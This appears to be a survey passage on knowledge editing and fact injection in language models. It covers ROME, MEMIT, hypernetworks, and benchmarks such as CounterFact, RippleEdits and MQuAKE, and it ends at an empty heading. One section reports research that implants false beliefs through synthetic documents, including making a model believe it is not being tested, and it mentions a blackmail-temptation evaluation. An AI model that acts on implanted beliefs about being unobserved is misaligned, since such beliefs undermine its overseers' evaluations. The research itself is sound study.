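# How far facts injected into a language model generalise: paraphrases, multi-hop questions, unseen entities and unseen relations

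## What it means to inject a fact and for the fact to propagate

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, which then stay fixed. The weights end up holding many facts from the training text in some form, so most models continue "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest". An injected fact is one that researchers add later by changing the weights again. They usually want the model to do more than repeat the fact. If a model has learned that a certain man was born in the United States, it should also be able to give the currency of the country where he was born, although nobody taught it that answer. An injected fact propagates when the model uses it correctly in questions like this, whose answers follow from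 the fact but were not taught, and this is much harder to achieve than repetition.

### Answering from the weights and from the prompt

A model can also take a fact from its prompt, the text a user gives it. In the football example from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), a model trained before the summer of 2026 has stored in its weights that Argentina are world champions. If a sentence in the prompt says that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final, the model can answer "Spain" when asked who the champions are. This doesn't change its weights, so in the next conversation, without that sentence, it answers "Argentina" again.

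The two routes run through different parts of the network. Current language models are mostly transformers, stacks of layers in which an attention part moves information between positions in the text and a feed-forward part processes each position separately. When the answer is in the prompt, attention can carry it to the position where the model produces its output. When the answer is only in the weights, the model has to retrieve it from them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced this retrieval in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They ran the model on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal states. Then they ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which tended to make it lose the answer "Seattle", and restored single states one at a time to see which brought the answer back.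 Over 1,000 statements, restoring states in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had an unexpectedly strong effect. Restoring the feed-forward parts there raised the answer's probability by an average of 6.6 percentage points, against 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers act roughly like a table that maps a name to facts about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

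If that picture is right, a question about "the country where Adam was born" poses a special problem, because the country's name never appears in the text. The model has to produce the name internally before it can look up anything about the country.

A model does not always follow its prompt either. Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by the matching question. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, and in one model, Qwen3-14B, rewording the question changed the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points.

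### Why anyone wants facts in the weights

One reason to inject facts is that a model's knowledge stops at a cutoff. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, point out that retraining from scratch is too expensive to repeat whenever the world changes. Putting the news in the prompt works for a few facts, but Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?*, ruled it out as a general solution because each added fact lengthens the text that the model must process for every question. Changing the weights instead requires computation up front, but it is of little use if the facts don't propagate. A model that names the new prime minister correctly but still gives the predecessor's party is arguably worse than one that is consistently a year behind.

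The other reason to inject a fact is to change what a model believes, in the thin sense that it behaves as if something were true. Safety researchers might want a model to believe that nobody is testing it, so they can see what it does. Telling it so in the prompt does not work well. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) put false facts in the prompt of an ordinary model, Qwen3-8B, and asked simple questions about them. The model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from in only 9% of its responses. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that prompted models used a false fact in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. The paper also tested how far a fact propagates. After teaching a model that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, the researchers had it write code for a smart oven, describe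 safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget, and checked whether the wrong temperature affected its answers.

Injected facts can be true. Anthropic trains its production models on generated documents about Claude's constitution, the text that sets out how the company wants the model to behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) identifies a key risk that a model memorises this text without internalising it, which would be a propagation failure with practical consequences. In the paper's experiments, models that recalled the constitution better also behaved better in a test that gave them a reason to blackmail someone, so the training seems to have done at least somewhat more than make them memorise the text.

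### One fact, five questions

*PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) introduces a test set, Controlled RippleEdit, built from short stories about invented people and companies. One story begins "Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S." and continues "He spent most of his adult life in South Korea." Researchers often write such facts as triplets of subject, relation and object, here (Adam Jacobson, born in, United States) and (Adam Jacobson, spent adult life in, South Korea). A model that has learned the story should be able to answer questions that vary widely in difficulty.

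| Kind of question | Example | Answer | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Adam Jacobson was born in which country? | The U.S. | The injected statement |
| Paraphrase | What is Adam Jacobson's native country? | The U.S. | The statement, under another wording |
| Reversed | Who was born in the U.S. and lived in South Korea as an adult? | Adam Jacobson | The statement, from object to subject |
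| Two-hop | What is the currency of the country where Adam Jacobson was born? | The U.S. dollar | The statement and an older fact |
| Specificity | What is the currency of the U.S.? | The U.S. dollar | The older fact only |

A verbatim question is one whose answer appears word for word in the injected statement, so a model can get it right by copying. Most paraphrase questions are verbatim in this sense too, which makes them a fairly low bar; passing them is called paraphrase generalisation. The answer to the reversed question also stands in the statement, but the model has to travel from the countries to the man. Many models fail at that, a failure known as the reversal curse. (A fair test needs a description that fits one person only, and plenty of real people fit this one.)

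A multi-hop question requires two or more facts in sequence, and the two-hop question is the simplest kind. The answer here does not appear in the story. The model must connect Adam Jacobson to the United States, then use a fact from its original training, that the US currency is the dollar. The United States is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but is not named in the question. A model that writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, called a chain of thought, can write down the bridge entity and refer back to it, while a model that answers immediately must do both hops internally.

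The example is useful because the two-hop question and the specificity question have the same answer and differ only in whether they describe the country or name it. If a model says that Adam was born in the U.S. and that the U.S. uses the dollar, but cannot give the currency of his native country, then it has both facts and fails to combine them.

### Three ways to inject a fact

The simplest method is to train on text. In continued pretraining the model predicts each token of the new text, as in its original training, and the weights are adjusted to make the actual tokens more probable. This minimises $-\log p(f)$, where $f$ is the text of the fact. Fine-tuning is the wider term for any further training, including training on questions with their answers. Öncel and colleagues continued the pretraining of six open models on web text from after their cutoffs, and five of the six got better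 at questions about later news. These were net gains, with many answers changing in both directions. OLMo2-7B, for example, went from wrong to right on 25.3% of the later true-or-false questions and from right to wrong on 13.1%. To implant a single false fact, Slocum and colleagues had another model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. All these variants reward the model only for predicting the text, so if the text about Adam never mentions money, the training does not directly reward predicting the dollar.

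Knowledge editing aims at one chosen fact and tries to leave all other behaviour alone. The best-known editor, ROME, comes from Meng and colleagues and builds on their look-up picture. It treats one feed-forward weight matrix $W$ as a memory that turns keys into values. The key $k_*$ is the internal state at the last token of the subject's name. The value $v_*$ is a vector, found by optimisation, that makes the model output the desired object. ROME then replaces the matrix by

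$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T},$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text and $\Lambda$ is a vector scaled so that $\hat W k_* = v_*$ holds exactly. Among all changes that achieve this, it is the one that disturbs the other stored entries least. A later editor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers. These editors need a story cut up into separate facts, and Onoe and colleagues observe that ROME works by rewriting what a model already holds about a subject, which suits the Space Needle better than someone the model has never met.

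A hypernetwork is a network that outputs changes to another network's weights, and it can be trained to inject facts. In MEND, an early editor of this kind, the hypernetwork takes the weight change that one ordinary training step on the fact would make and transforms it into a more useful one. It is meta-trained on many example injections. Each round applies the hypernetwork's change to the model, tests the changed model on questions, and adjusts the hypernetwork to improve the answers while keeping predictions on unrelated text unchanged. The choice of questions matters a great deal. MEND is trained with paraphrases of the fact, while Liu and colleagues' PropMEND is trained with questions about its consequences.

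Other hypernetworks output the change directly as a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank addition to the weight matrices that leaves the original weights fixed. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, give their hypernetwork a set of facts written as sentences. Doc-to-LoRA and SHINE, the two systems that Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) examine in *Latent Merger*, turn a whole document into an adapter in one pass. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a hypernetwork for a model with 284 billion weights. With the adapter in place, the model correctly predicts 84.9% of the tokens of a new document, about 22 percentage points more than without it. This accuracy measures recitation, whereas answering the two-hop question requires combining two facts.

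### Three meanings of "unseen"

No text in the model's training mentioned Adam Jacobson, because Liu and colleagues made him up. Real entities missing from a model's training are also common. Onoe and colleagues mention COVID-19, which did not exist when BERT, a language model from 2018, was trained.

South Korea appears thousands of times in the training data of any current language model, but a hypernetwork may have gone through its whole meta-training without one example that involved the country. It would then not have been trained to connect new facts to South Korea. The same can happen with a relation such as "currency of". The terms unseen entity and unseen relation are best reserved for cases like these, where the entity or relation is covered in the language model's training but missing from the injection method's training. This is one form of being out-of-distribution, which means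 differing from the training examples in some stated respect (entity, relation, domain or wording).

A model can also train on two facts without ever seeing them combined. Suppose it has trained separately on Adam's birthplace and on the American currency, and no training example chained Adam's birthplace to anything further. A two-hop question about the currency used where Adam was born then relies on familiar facts, and only the chaining is new. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) describes fresh facts in the weights as easy to recite and harder to use. One of its invented facts is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. Reciting this is easier than working out that a Zorvathine vessel would melt while holding liquid nitrogen. It is hard to be sure that two facts never occurred together in a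 web-trained model's data, so the cleanest evidence on this point comes from models whose entire training text the experimenters wrote.

### How the scores work

Efficacy is accuracy on the questions that the new fact should affect, and specificity is accuracy on those it should leave alone. Both are simple averages. For a set $Q$ of questions $q$ with correct answers $a$,

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(q,a)\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the model's answer to } q \text{ matches } a\big],$$

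where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The names vary, unfortunately. Meng and colleagues use "efficacy" for the edited statement alone and score paraphrases separately, so 99% efficacy in their sense is compatible with no propagation at all. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists reliability, generalisation and locality as the traditional trio, for the edited prompt, its paraphrases and unrelated prompts. Specificity has a wrinkle of its own. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) defines it as keeping the model's earlier prediction, right or wrong, whereas Liu and colleagues check against the correct answer.

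Scoring also requires a rule for what counts as a match. Exact match looks for the reference answer as a string in the output. It is repeatable and takes little compute, but it marks "the American dollar" wrong if the list of accepted answers has only "USD". Many studies therefore give the question, the reference answer and the model's answer to a second language model, which judges whether the answer is correct. The score then depends on how lenient the judge is, which the score alone doesn't show. O'Neill and colleagues graded every answer twice, strictly (only the exact conclusion required counts as correct) and leniently (any answer that contains the relevant fact counts). For models trained on one repeated statement, the lenient score was 26 to 28 points higher, which indicates that these models can state a fact without being able to apply it.

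Some older tests count an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, without checking what the model writes. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) points out that the model may still not write the new answer, or may start with it and then revert to the old one a few words later. The paper's stricter test accepts an edit only if the model's output, up to 50 tokens long, contains the new answer and not the old one.

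### Two reference points

A score of 30% on two-hop questions means little without the unedited model's score as a lower reference point. The unedited model has no information about Adam Jacobson, but it can guess the dollar, which is a likely answer. On Liu and colleagues' stories, the unedited Qwen-2.5-1.5B model got 8.0% of the multi-hop questions right. It answered 91.2% of the matching specificity questions correctly, so it already had most of the older facts.

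The upper reference point is the in-context baseline, which is the same unedited model with the new fact placed in its prompt. It shows how well the model can use the fact when it doesn't have to store it. Liu and colleagues measured 63.1%, and the gap between 8.0% and 63.1% is roughly how much an injection method could improve the score. The remaining 37 points come from questions that this small model gets wrong even with the story in its prompt, so they should not be counted against the injection. O'Neill and colleagues found a wider range, from 4% to 91% under lenient grading. Onoe and colleagues found that defining the new entity in the prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, from 34.1% to 60.0%. As a control, they used a randomly chosen definition of something else, which lowered accuracy to 27.7%, so the gain came from the definition's content and not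 from the extra text.

A hypernetwork trained on similar questions can beat the in-context baseline, so the baseline is not a strict upper limit. PropMEND beat it by 0.9 points on questions of the kind it had trained on. The baseline is also harder to interpret when the new fact contradicts an old one, because the prompt then conflicts with what is stored in the weights. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) notes that changing a well-established fact also clashes with related facts and common sense from pretraining, and produces failures that a real update would not. The Adam Jacobson example avoids these problems because the model has not learned an earlier birthplace for him.

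## Tests of edited models with reworded questions and changed contexts

The mildest test of an injected fact is to reword the question. For several years the leading knowledge-editing methods seemed to pass this test almost perfectly, but several stricter tests in 2025 gave much lower scores. Both results depend a lot on how these methods write a fact into the network.

### How locate-then-edit methods work

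ROME, MEMIT and the later AlphaEdit are locate-then-edit methods. They first find the layers that seem to retrieve a fact, then change the weights there directly, for example to make a model place the Space Needle in Paris. All three use ROME's description of a feed-forward weight matrix $W$ as a memory in which keys retrieve values.

In ROME, Meng and colleagues begin with the key. They run the model on 50 short random texts followed by "Space Needle", record the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of the name, and take the average, $k_*$. Next they need a value that makes the model answer "Paris". Gradient descent finds the vector $z$ that minimises

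$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_z(\text{Paris}\mid x_j+p)\;+\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot\mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid p')\big).$$

Here $p$ is a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", the $x_j$ are the random texts, and $P_z$ is the model's prediction when $z$ replaces the layer's output at the end of the name. The first term rewards predicting "Paris". The second penalises changes in how the model continues $p'$, "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. The best $z$ becomes $v_*$.

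ROME's update formula also determines what happens to every other input. For any key $k$,

$$\hat W k = Wk + (v_*-Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*},$$

where $C$ is again the summary of ordinary keys. The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle's own key and close to 0 for a key that has little in common with it. So the edit only ever adds one fixed vector, and the amount depends on how closely the current key resembles that of the subject's name.

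This ties the edit to a string of text. A question about "the tower from the 1962 World's Fair" doesn't contain the name, so the edit has little effect on it unless the model's internal state there resembles the one at "Needle". Any question that contains the name gets the added vector, whatever its topic. In a transformer of this kind, each position draws only on earlier tokens, so the state at "Needle" is the same in "The Space Needle is in", "The Space Needle is not in" and "The Space Needle was designed by", and only the later layers can determine whether "Paris" fits.

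MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced, writes thousands of facts at once. Its update to a layer is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{T}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}.$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, $R$ is the difference between the values they should produce and the values they produce now, and $C_0$ represents the keys of old facts, with a weight the user sets. This update minimises the total squared error over old and new facts, so unlike ROME it can leave a new fact somewhat short of its target. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, MEMIT spreads the change over layers 3 to 8 in order. At each layer it divides what is still missing equally among the layers that remain, so layer 3 supplies a sixth, layer 4 supplies a fifth of the remainder, and layer 8 supplies everything left over.

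*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds stronger protection for old facts. Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, give its update as

$$\Delta = R\,K^{T}P\,(K_pK_p^{T}P+KK^{T}P+I)^{-1},$$

where $K$ holds the new keys, $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, $I$ is the identity matrix and $P$ is a projection that removes the directions occupied by the keys of unrelated facts. The update should then have almost no effect on those facts. None of this changes where the key comes from, which is still the last token of the subject's name.

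### zsRE, CounterFact and the early scores

Most early results come from two benchmarks, zsRE and CounterFact. Each record in zsRE, a collection of factual questions, has a fact, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact. CounterFact has 21,919 statements. The new object is always false, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out, so a model is unlikely to have learned it already. In one example from the MEMIT paper, the model is edited to say that Michael Jordan plays baseball. "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" then tests paraphrase generalisation, and "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" tests specificity.

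Meng and colleagues made 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J at once. The edited model scored 96.7% on the edited questions and 89.7% on their paraphrases, up from 26.4% and 25.8% before editing.

One reason is that an ordinary paraphrase keeps the subject's name and changes the words around it, and an edit that responds to the name handles this kind of change most easily. Another is the scoring. On zsRE, researchers usually check whether each token of the correct answer is the model's most probable choice. On CounterFact, they use the two-way comparison, which only requires the new object to be more probable than the old one.

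Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, applied several scoring rules to the same edited models. They made 16 edits at a time to GPT-J and compared MEMIT with a LoRA adapter and with two methods that put the new facts in the prompt. On CounterFact, MEMIT came first of the four under the two-way comparison, with 86.6%, and last under the token-by-token rule, with 31.2%. Even the unedited model got 61.4% under the two-way comparison, presumably in part because the benchmark includes questions that an edit should leave alone. Searching the generated text for the right answer can count an irrelevant mention as correct. Given the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", one edited model wrote a few sentences about the Italian parliament and was scored as correct because it then mentioned that De Gasperi was born in Rome.

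### Ordinary question answering

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested edits the way people normally test question answering. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three existing datasets. One question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", which GPT-4 paraphrased as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" For each question that a model got wrong, they edited the right answer into a fresh copy of the original model and asked again.

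On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. FT-M, which is plain fine-tuning on the answer, scored 61.1%, a corrected version of ROME scored 58.5%, and MEMIT scored 55.2%. GRACE (1.2%) and WISE (21.6%), which keep their edits in added modules, pull the average down a lot.

To find out what lowered the scores, Yang and colleagues varied the test conditions separately on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8b. Their results can be arranged in rows, with one more condition changed in each row.

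| Test condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| An instruction precedes the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| A language model judges the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The third row removes teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the earlier tokens of the correct answer and the model predicts only the next one. With teacher forcing, a model that would have named the wrong husband still receives "Horacio" and may well get "Coppola" right. The change in the last row causes the largest drop. The idealised test cuts the output to the length of the correct answer, and this row removes the cut. Without it, one edited model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics by writing "Wilhelm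 Conrad Röntgen" three times, and another wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd."

Some of this drop occurs because the edited model has stored the new fact but keeps generating text after stating it. ROME's optimisation rewards only the tokens of the new object, so it doesn't train the model to end its answer there. The extra text is still a problem for users, particularly when it is wrong.

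Rewording the questions lowers scores further. With Llama-2-7b-chat under the realistic conditions, ROME fell from 58.5% on the edited QAEdit questions to 41.1% on their paraphrases, MEMIT from 55.2% to 45.0%, and FT-M from 61.1% to 56.0%. The drop was much larger on CounterFact, where ROME fell from 83.6% to 42.0%. ROME scored only 45.2% on those paraphrases even in the idealised test, so the very high CounterFact scores of earlier years depended heavily on the two-way comparison.

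When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits to each model, the average over all six editors and three models fell to 9.3%. ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less on QAEdit and answered almost no unrelated questions correctly, so the models had broken down rather than just forgotten the new facts. A year earlier, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) described the same process in GPT-J, where successive MEMIT edits steadily damaged other stored facts.

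### Negated statements and true-or-false questions

A model that has learned that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* with nine locate-then-edit methods, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, the model gave the new object for 98.2% of the edited CounterFact statements and for 69.4% of their negated versions. When they reversed the experiment, editing in "is not English" and testing with "is", the model still answered "English" in 81.5% of cases.

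Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. In their view, editing creates a shortcut from the name to the new word that bypasses the meaning of the sentence. A more specific explanation is that the key is computed at "Darrieux", before "not" appears, so the edited layers receive the same key and produce the same output with or without the negation. This also fits the reversed experiment, where the optimisation raises the probability of "English" after the negated prompt and the resulting vector has much the same effect without the negation.

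These results call for some caution, though, because the study reports no negation scores for the unedited model. That model might also continue "is not" with "English", since people typically deny something that a reader could have assumed. A baseline with the new fact in the prompt would help as well. On the Wiki-CounterFact dataset, MEMIT's rate was 77.5% for plain statements and only 6.2% for negated ones, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets.

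In their other test, which is harder to dismiss, they asked the edited models whether the statement "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false. The right answer is "true", so raising the probability of the word "English" doesn't help. They left out statements that the model had called true both before and after the edit. MEMIT's accuracy on CounterFact was 64.6% with Llama-3-8B and 37.3% with Qwen2.5-7B, although both models completed the edited statement correctly more than 93% of the time. So a model can reliably produce a new fact and still reject a statement of it.

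### A sentence before the question

Words in front of the subject can change the key, and they can also make the model more likely to give the old answer. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* measures the effect of preceding text with a benchmark called CHED. For each CounterFact edit, CHED uses entities that Wikidata links to the subject, the old object or the new object, and GPT-4o mini wrote a short sentence containing each one. If the edit turns Michael Jordan from a basketball player into a soccer player, the prompt might open with a sentence about FIBA, the international basketball federation.

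After 1,000 MEMIT edits, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer 90.9% of the time when no text came before the statement. Adding a sentence with a word linked to the old object lowered this to 72.7%, and adding one that named the old object lowered it to 46.4%. Naming the new object raised it slightly, to 93.6%. In a separate comparison with shorter outputs, random sentences interfered less than the chosen ones, so the content of the added text matters, not just its presence. The same sentences also interfered more in a user's message than as plain text before the statement.

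The 46.4% probably overstates the problem. One of the sentences says that Jordan "started playing basketball in high school", and a model that calls him a basketball player may be following its prompt. The test also rejects any output that mentions the old object, and the model is more likely to mention it when the prompt already has. The FIBA sentence doesn't mention Jordan, so the drop to 72.7% is better evidence that the model still holds the old fact and that a related word can make the model produce it.

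### One mask that reverses many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked directly for the old facts in edited models. They made 3,000 ROME edits, each in a separate copy of the model, using ten CounterFact relations. They then trained a single mask $K$, a grid of ones and zeros, for all the edited matrices. Multiplying an edited matrix by the mask, $\hat W \odot K$, deletes the weights where $K$ is 0. They trained the mask to make the old object more probable than the new one while deleting few weights (about 10% of the layer in GPT-2 XL) and keeping the model's other predictions close to those of the original model.

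On 1,700 new facts from the same relations, the mask made the old object more probable again for 82% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 79% in LLaMA-3.2 3B. Before masking, the old object was more probable for only 0.2% and 0% of edits. Without retraining, the mask also reversed 77% of 1,000 edits from ten relations outside its training data in GPT-2 XL, and 59% in LLaMA-3.2 3B.

The mask only deletes weights and was not trained on these subjects, so it cannot contain their old facts, and the rest of the network must have kept them. Holmov and colleagues argue that edits work by producing a signal strong enough to override the old facts. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer was 35 times its normal size. Attention in later layers responded strongly to it, while the later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. The edited model gave its new answers an average probability of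 0.87, whereas the original model had given its own answers 0.045. LLaMA-3.2 showed the same pattern more weakly. With the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate dropped from 98% to 38%, so most edits depend on the weights that the mask removes.

Edits also leave recognisable traces. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that it can be possible to identify the edited layer from the form of a ROME update, and the relation in the edited fact from the edited weights.

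For ROME and MEMIT, this is good evidence that the old fact survives and that the edit overrides it. It is weaker evidence that the model has learned nothing new. ROME adds a small matrix to only one of the model's many layers, so it would be surprising if every trace of the old fact disappeared. A person who learns that a friend has moved also remembers the old address. The study doesn't compare edited facts with facts learned through ordinary training, which might be just as easy to mask out. Its criterion is also lenient, since the old object only has to rank above the new one. In GPT-2 XL, however, the masked model's top prediction matched the original model's for 77% of the held-out facts.

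Holmov and colleagues also say that overriding explains why edits fail to propagate to related facts. This is plausible, because if the later layers still process the Space Needle as a building in Seattle, there is no reason for the model's answer about its local newspaper to change. But the link to propagation is an inference, because the experiments measured only the edited statements.

### What the editors can say in reply

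MEMIT looks better when compared with an in-context baseline, in which the facts are put in the prompt. Pohl and colleagues scored both methods by searching the generated text. On GPT-J, MEMIT scored 46.2% on CounterFact and 62.9% on zsRE, nearly as high as the baseline's 51.1% and 65.6%. The gap was larger on the smaller GPT-2 XL, where MEMIT was 30 points behind the baseline on zsRE.

The collapse after many edits also looks at least partly fixable. Liu and colleagues added a feature of AlphaEdit to MEMIT and the other editors, so that earlier edits count among the facts to preserve. With this feature, MEMIT scored 98.2% on CounterFact after 2,000 edits made in batches. That score isn't directly comparable with the near-zero scores Yang and colleagues found, because the batches, questions and scoring all differ. The form of the fact seems to matter too. In the context study, 1,000 MEMIT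 edits under the same strict test succeeded for 90.9% of CounterFact's statements but only 48.7% of zsRE's questions.

CoRE, an editing method from the same group as CHED, partly fixes the context problem by changing how MEMIT finds its value vector. During the optimisation, it places combinations of the subject, the old object and the new object before the prompt, and it penalises differences between the model's internal states across those contexts. On Llama-3-8B, this raised success from 72.7% to 83.1% when the prompt followed sentences linked to the old object, and from 46.4% to 55.4% when it followed sentences that named the old object. Paraphrase scores rose from 73.2% to 79.7%, with no loss of specificity.

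SUIT aims to reduce damage to other facts. Park and colleagues computed the keys of 10,000 entities, found the directions that most of them share, such as those that mark a word as a proper noun, and removed these from the key before editing. They also restricted the change in the value to two directions, one that promotes the new object and one that suppresses the old. On three models, SUIT preserved unrelated facts much better than AlphaEdit did, without making the edits less successful. A more specific key should make the edit less likely to affect facts about the Eiffel Tower, but it probably also makes a description of the Space Needle less likely to trigger the edit.

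## Tests of edited models on the consequences of a fact

Reworded questions test whether a model can recall the injected fact itself. In 2023, Onoe and colleagues tested simple inferences, for example whether a model that learns from a definition that something is a TV show infers that people can watch it.

The test has 170 fill-in-the-gap sentences covering 85 entities, with several options for each gap. For example, one definition describes *Dracula* as a horror television serial, and the model has to complete "Dracula makes me feel" with "scared" and not with "athletic" or "brave". Fine-tuning GPT-Neo on the definitions raised its accuracy from 34.1% to 57.7%, nearly as high as the 60.0% it reached with the definition in its prompt. However, its accuracy on sentences about other, similar entities fell from 34.1% to 18.3%, so it may have partly learned to prefer certain answers whatever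 the subject, rather than to draw inferences from the definitions.

Their harder test used 1,000 real Wikipedia sentences about entities that first appeared in 2020 or 2021. Here the model had no options to choose from, and the measure was perplexity,

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t)\Big),$$

where $p(y_t)$ is the probability the model gives to each of the $T$ missing tokens. Lower is better. Putting the definition in the prompt lowered GPT-Neo's perplexity from 38.8 to 22.5, so the definitions were informative. Fine-tuning on them lowered it only to 36.8, and MEND raised it to 48.6. On 152 sentences whose missing words appear in the definition, both methods worked much better: fine-tuning lowered perplexity from 21.1 to 12.1, and MEND lowered it to 12.6. Onoe and colleagues concluded that these methods help only when the taught sentence and the tested one share words.

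### Six kinds of consequence

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced RippleEdits, the benchmark that most later work uses, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They define a ripple effect as the set of other facts that have to change when one fact changes. Their standard example is an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, and they test six things about this edit.

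| Criterion | Test question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who are the siblings of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Member of Parliament |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
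| Preservation | Who is a sibling of Prince, apart from the new one? | Tyka Nelson |
| Relation specificity | Who is the mother of Prince? | Mattie Shaw |

The first four criteria measure efficacy and the last two measure specificity. Both compositionality criteria use two-hop questions. In Compositionality I, the edited fact $(e, r, o^*)$ is the first hop, an older fact about the new object, $(o^*, r', z)$, is the second, and the answer is $z$. In Compositionality II, an older fact that leads to the subject, $(e', r', e)$, comes before the edited fact, and the answer is $o^*$.

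Cohen and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database of triplets, and wrote logical rules and sentence templates for 54 relations. Their edits fall into three groups: 2,000 facts that were recent at the time, 1,000 facts about randomly chosen entities and 1,000 facts about popular entities. In the random and popular groups, they replaced the true object with a false one of the same type, such as London for the capital of France.

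The scores cover only edits that succeeded, and only questions that rest on facts the model already had. ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of edits. The in-context baseline beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA-7B and by more than 10 on GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights). Scores for subject aliasing never fell below 86.8%, but ROME on GPT-2 XL scored only 26.5% on logical generalisation and about 38% on each kind of compositionality. Popular entities were especially hard. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for random entities and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a popular entity has many more related facts that need to change.

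Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA-7B. In 20.5% of them the model gave the old answer, in 45% it wrote something like "unknown" or "a mystery", and in 34.5% it gave a wrong object or unrelated text. If the edits had left the surrounding knowledge unchanged, the old answer should have been much more common.

### Longer chains

MQuAKE, which Zhong, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, has questions with two, three or four hops. If an edit makes Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, the model should say that the author of *Misery* is British. Some questions depend on several edits. If edits make Lou Pearlman a citizen of India and Taloga the capital of India, the model should name Taloga as the capital of Pearlman's country. Each question comes in three phrasings, and the model passes if it answers any of them correctly.

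In *RIPPLECOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-J edited with ROME answered 33.8% of two-hop questions, 9.1% of three-hop questions and 11.4% of four-hop questions. With MEMIT, it answered 22.5%, 6.0% and 8.4%. MEMIT's overall score was 12.3% when the model received the edits for one case at a time, and 1.8% when it received the edits for 3,000 cases together.

Editors' scores on some consequences have barely moved since these tests, although language models have improved greatly. In 2023, ROME on LLaMA-7B reached 22.0% on logical generalisation for popular entities. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured 18.6% for MEMIT on the stronger Llama-3-8B. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier test left out questions that rest on facts the model lacked. Still, there is no sign that a better model alone solves the problem. Researchers have learned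 more about what the scores measure, and several newer methods give the editor or the model much more help.

### Answers that appear in the injected sentence

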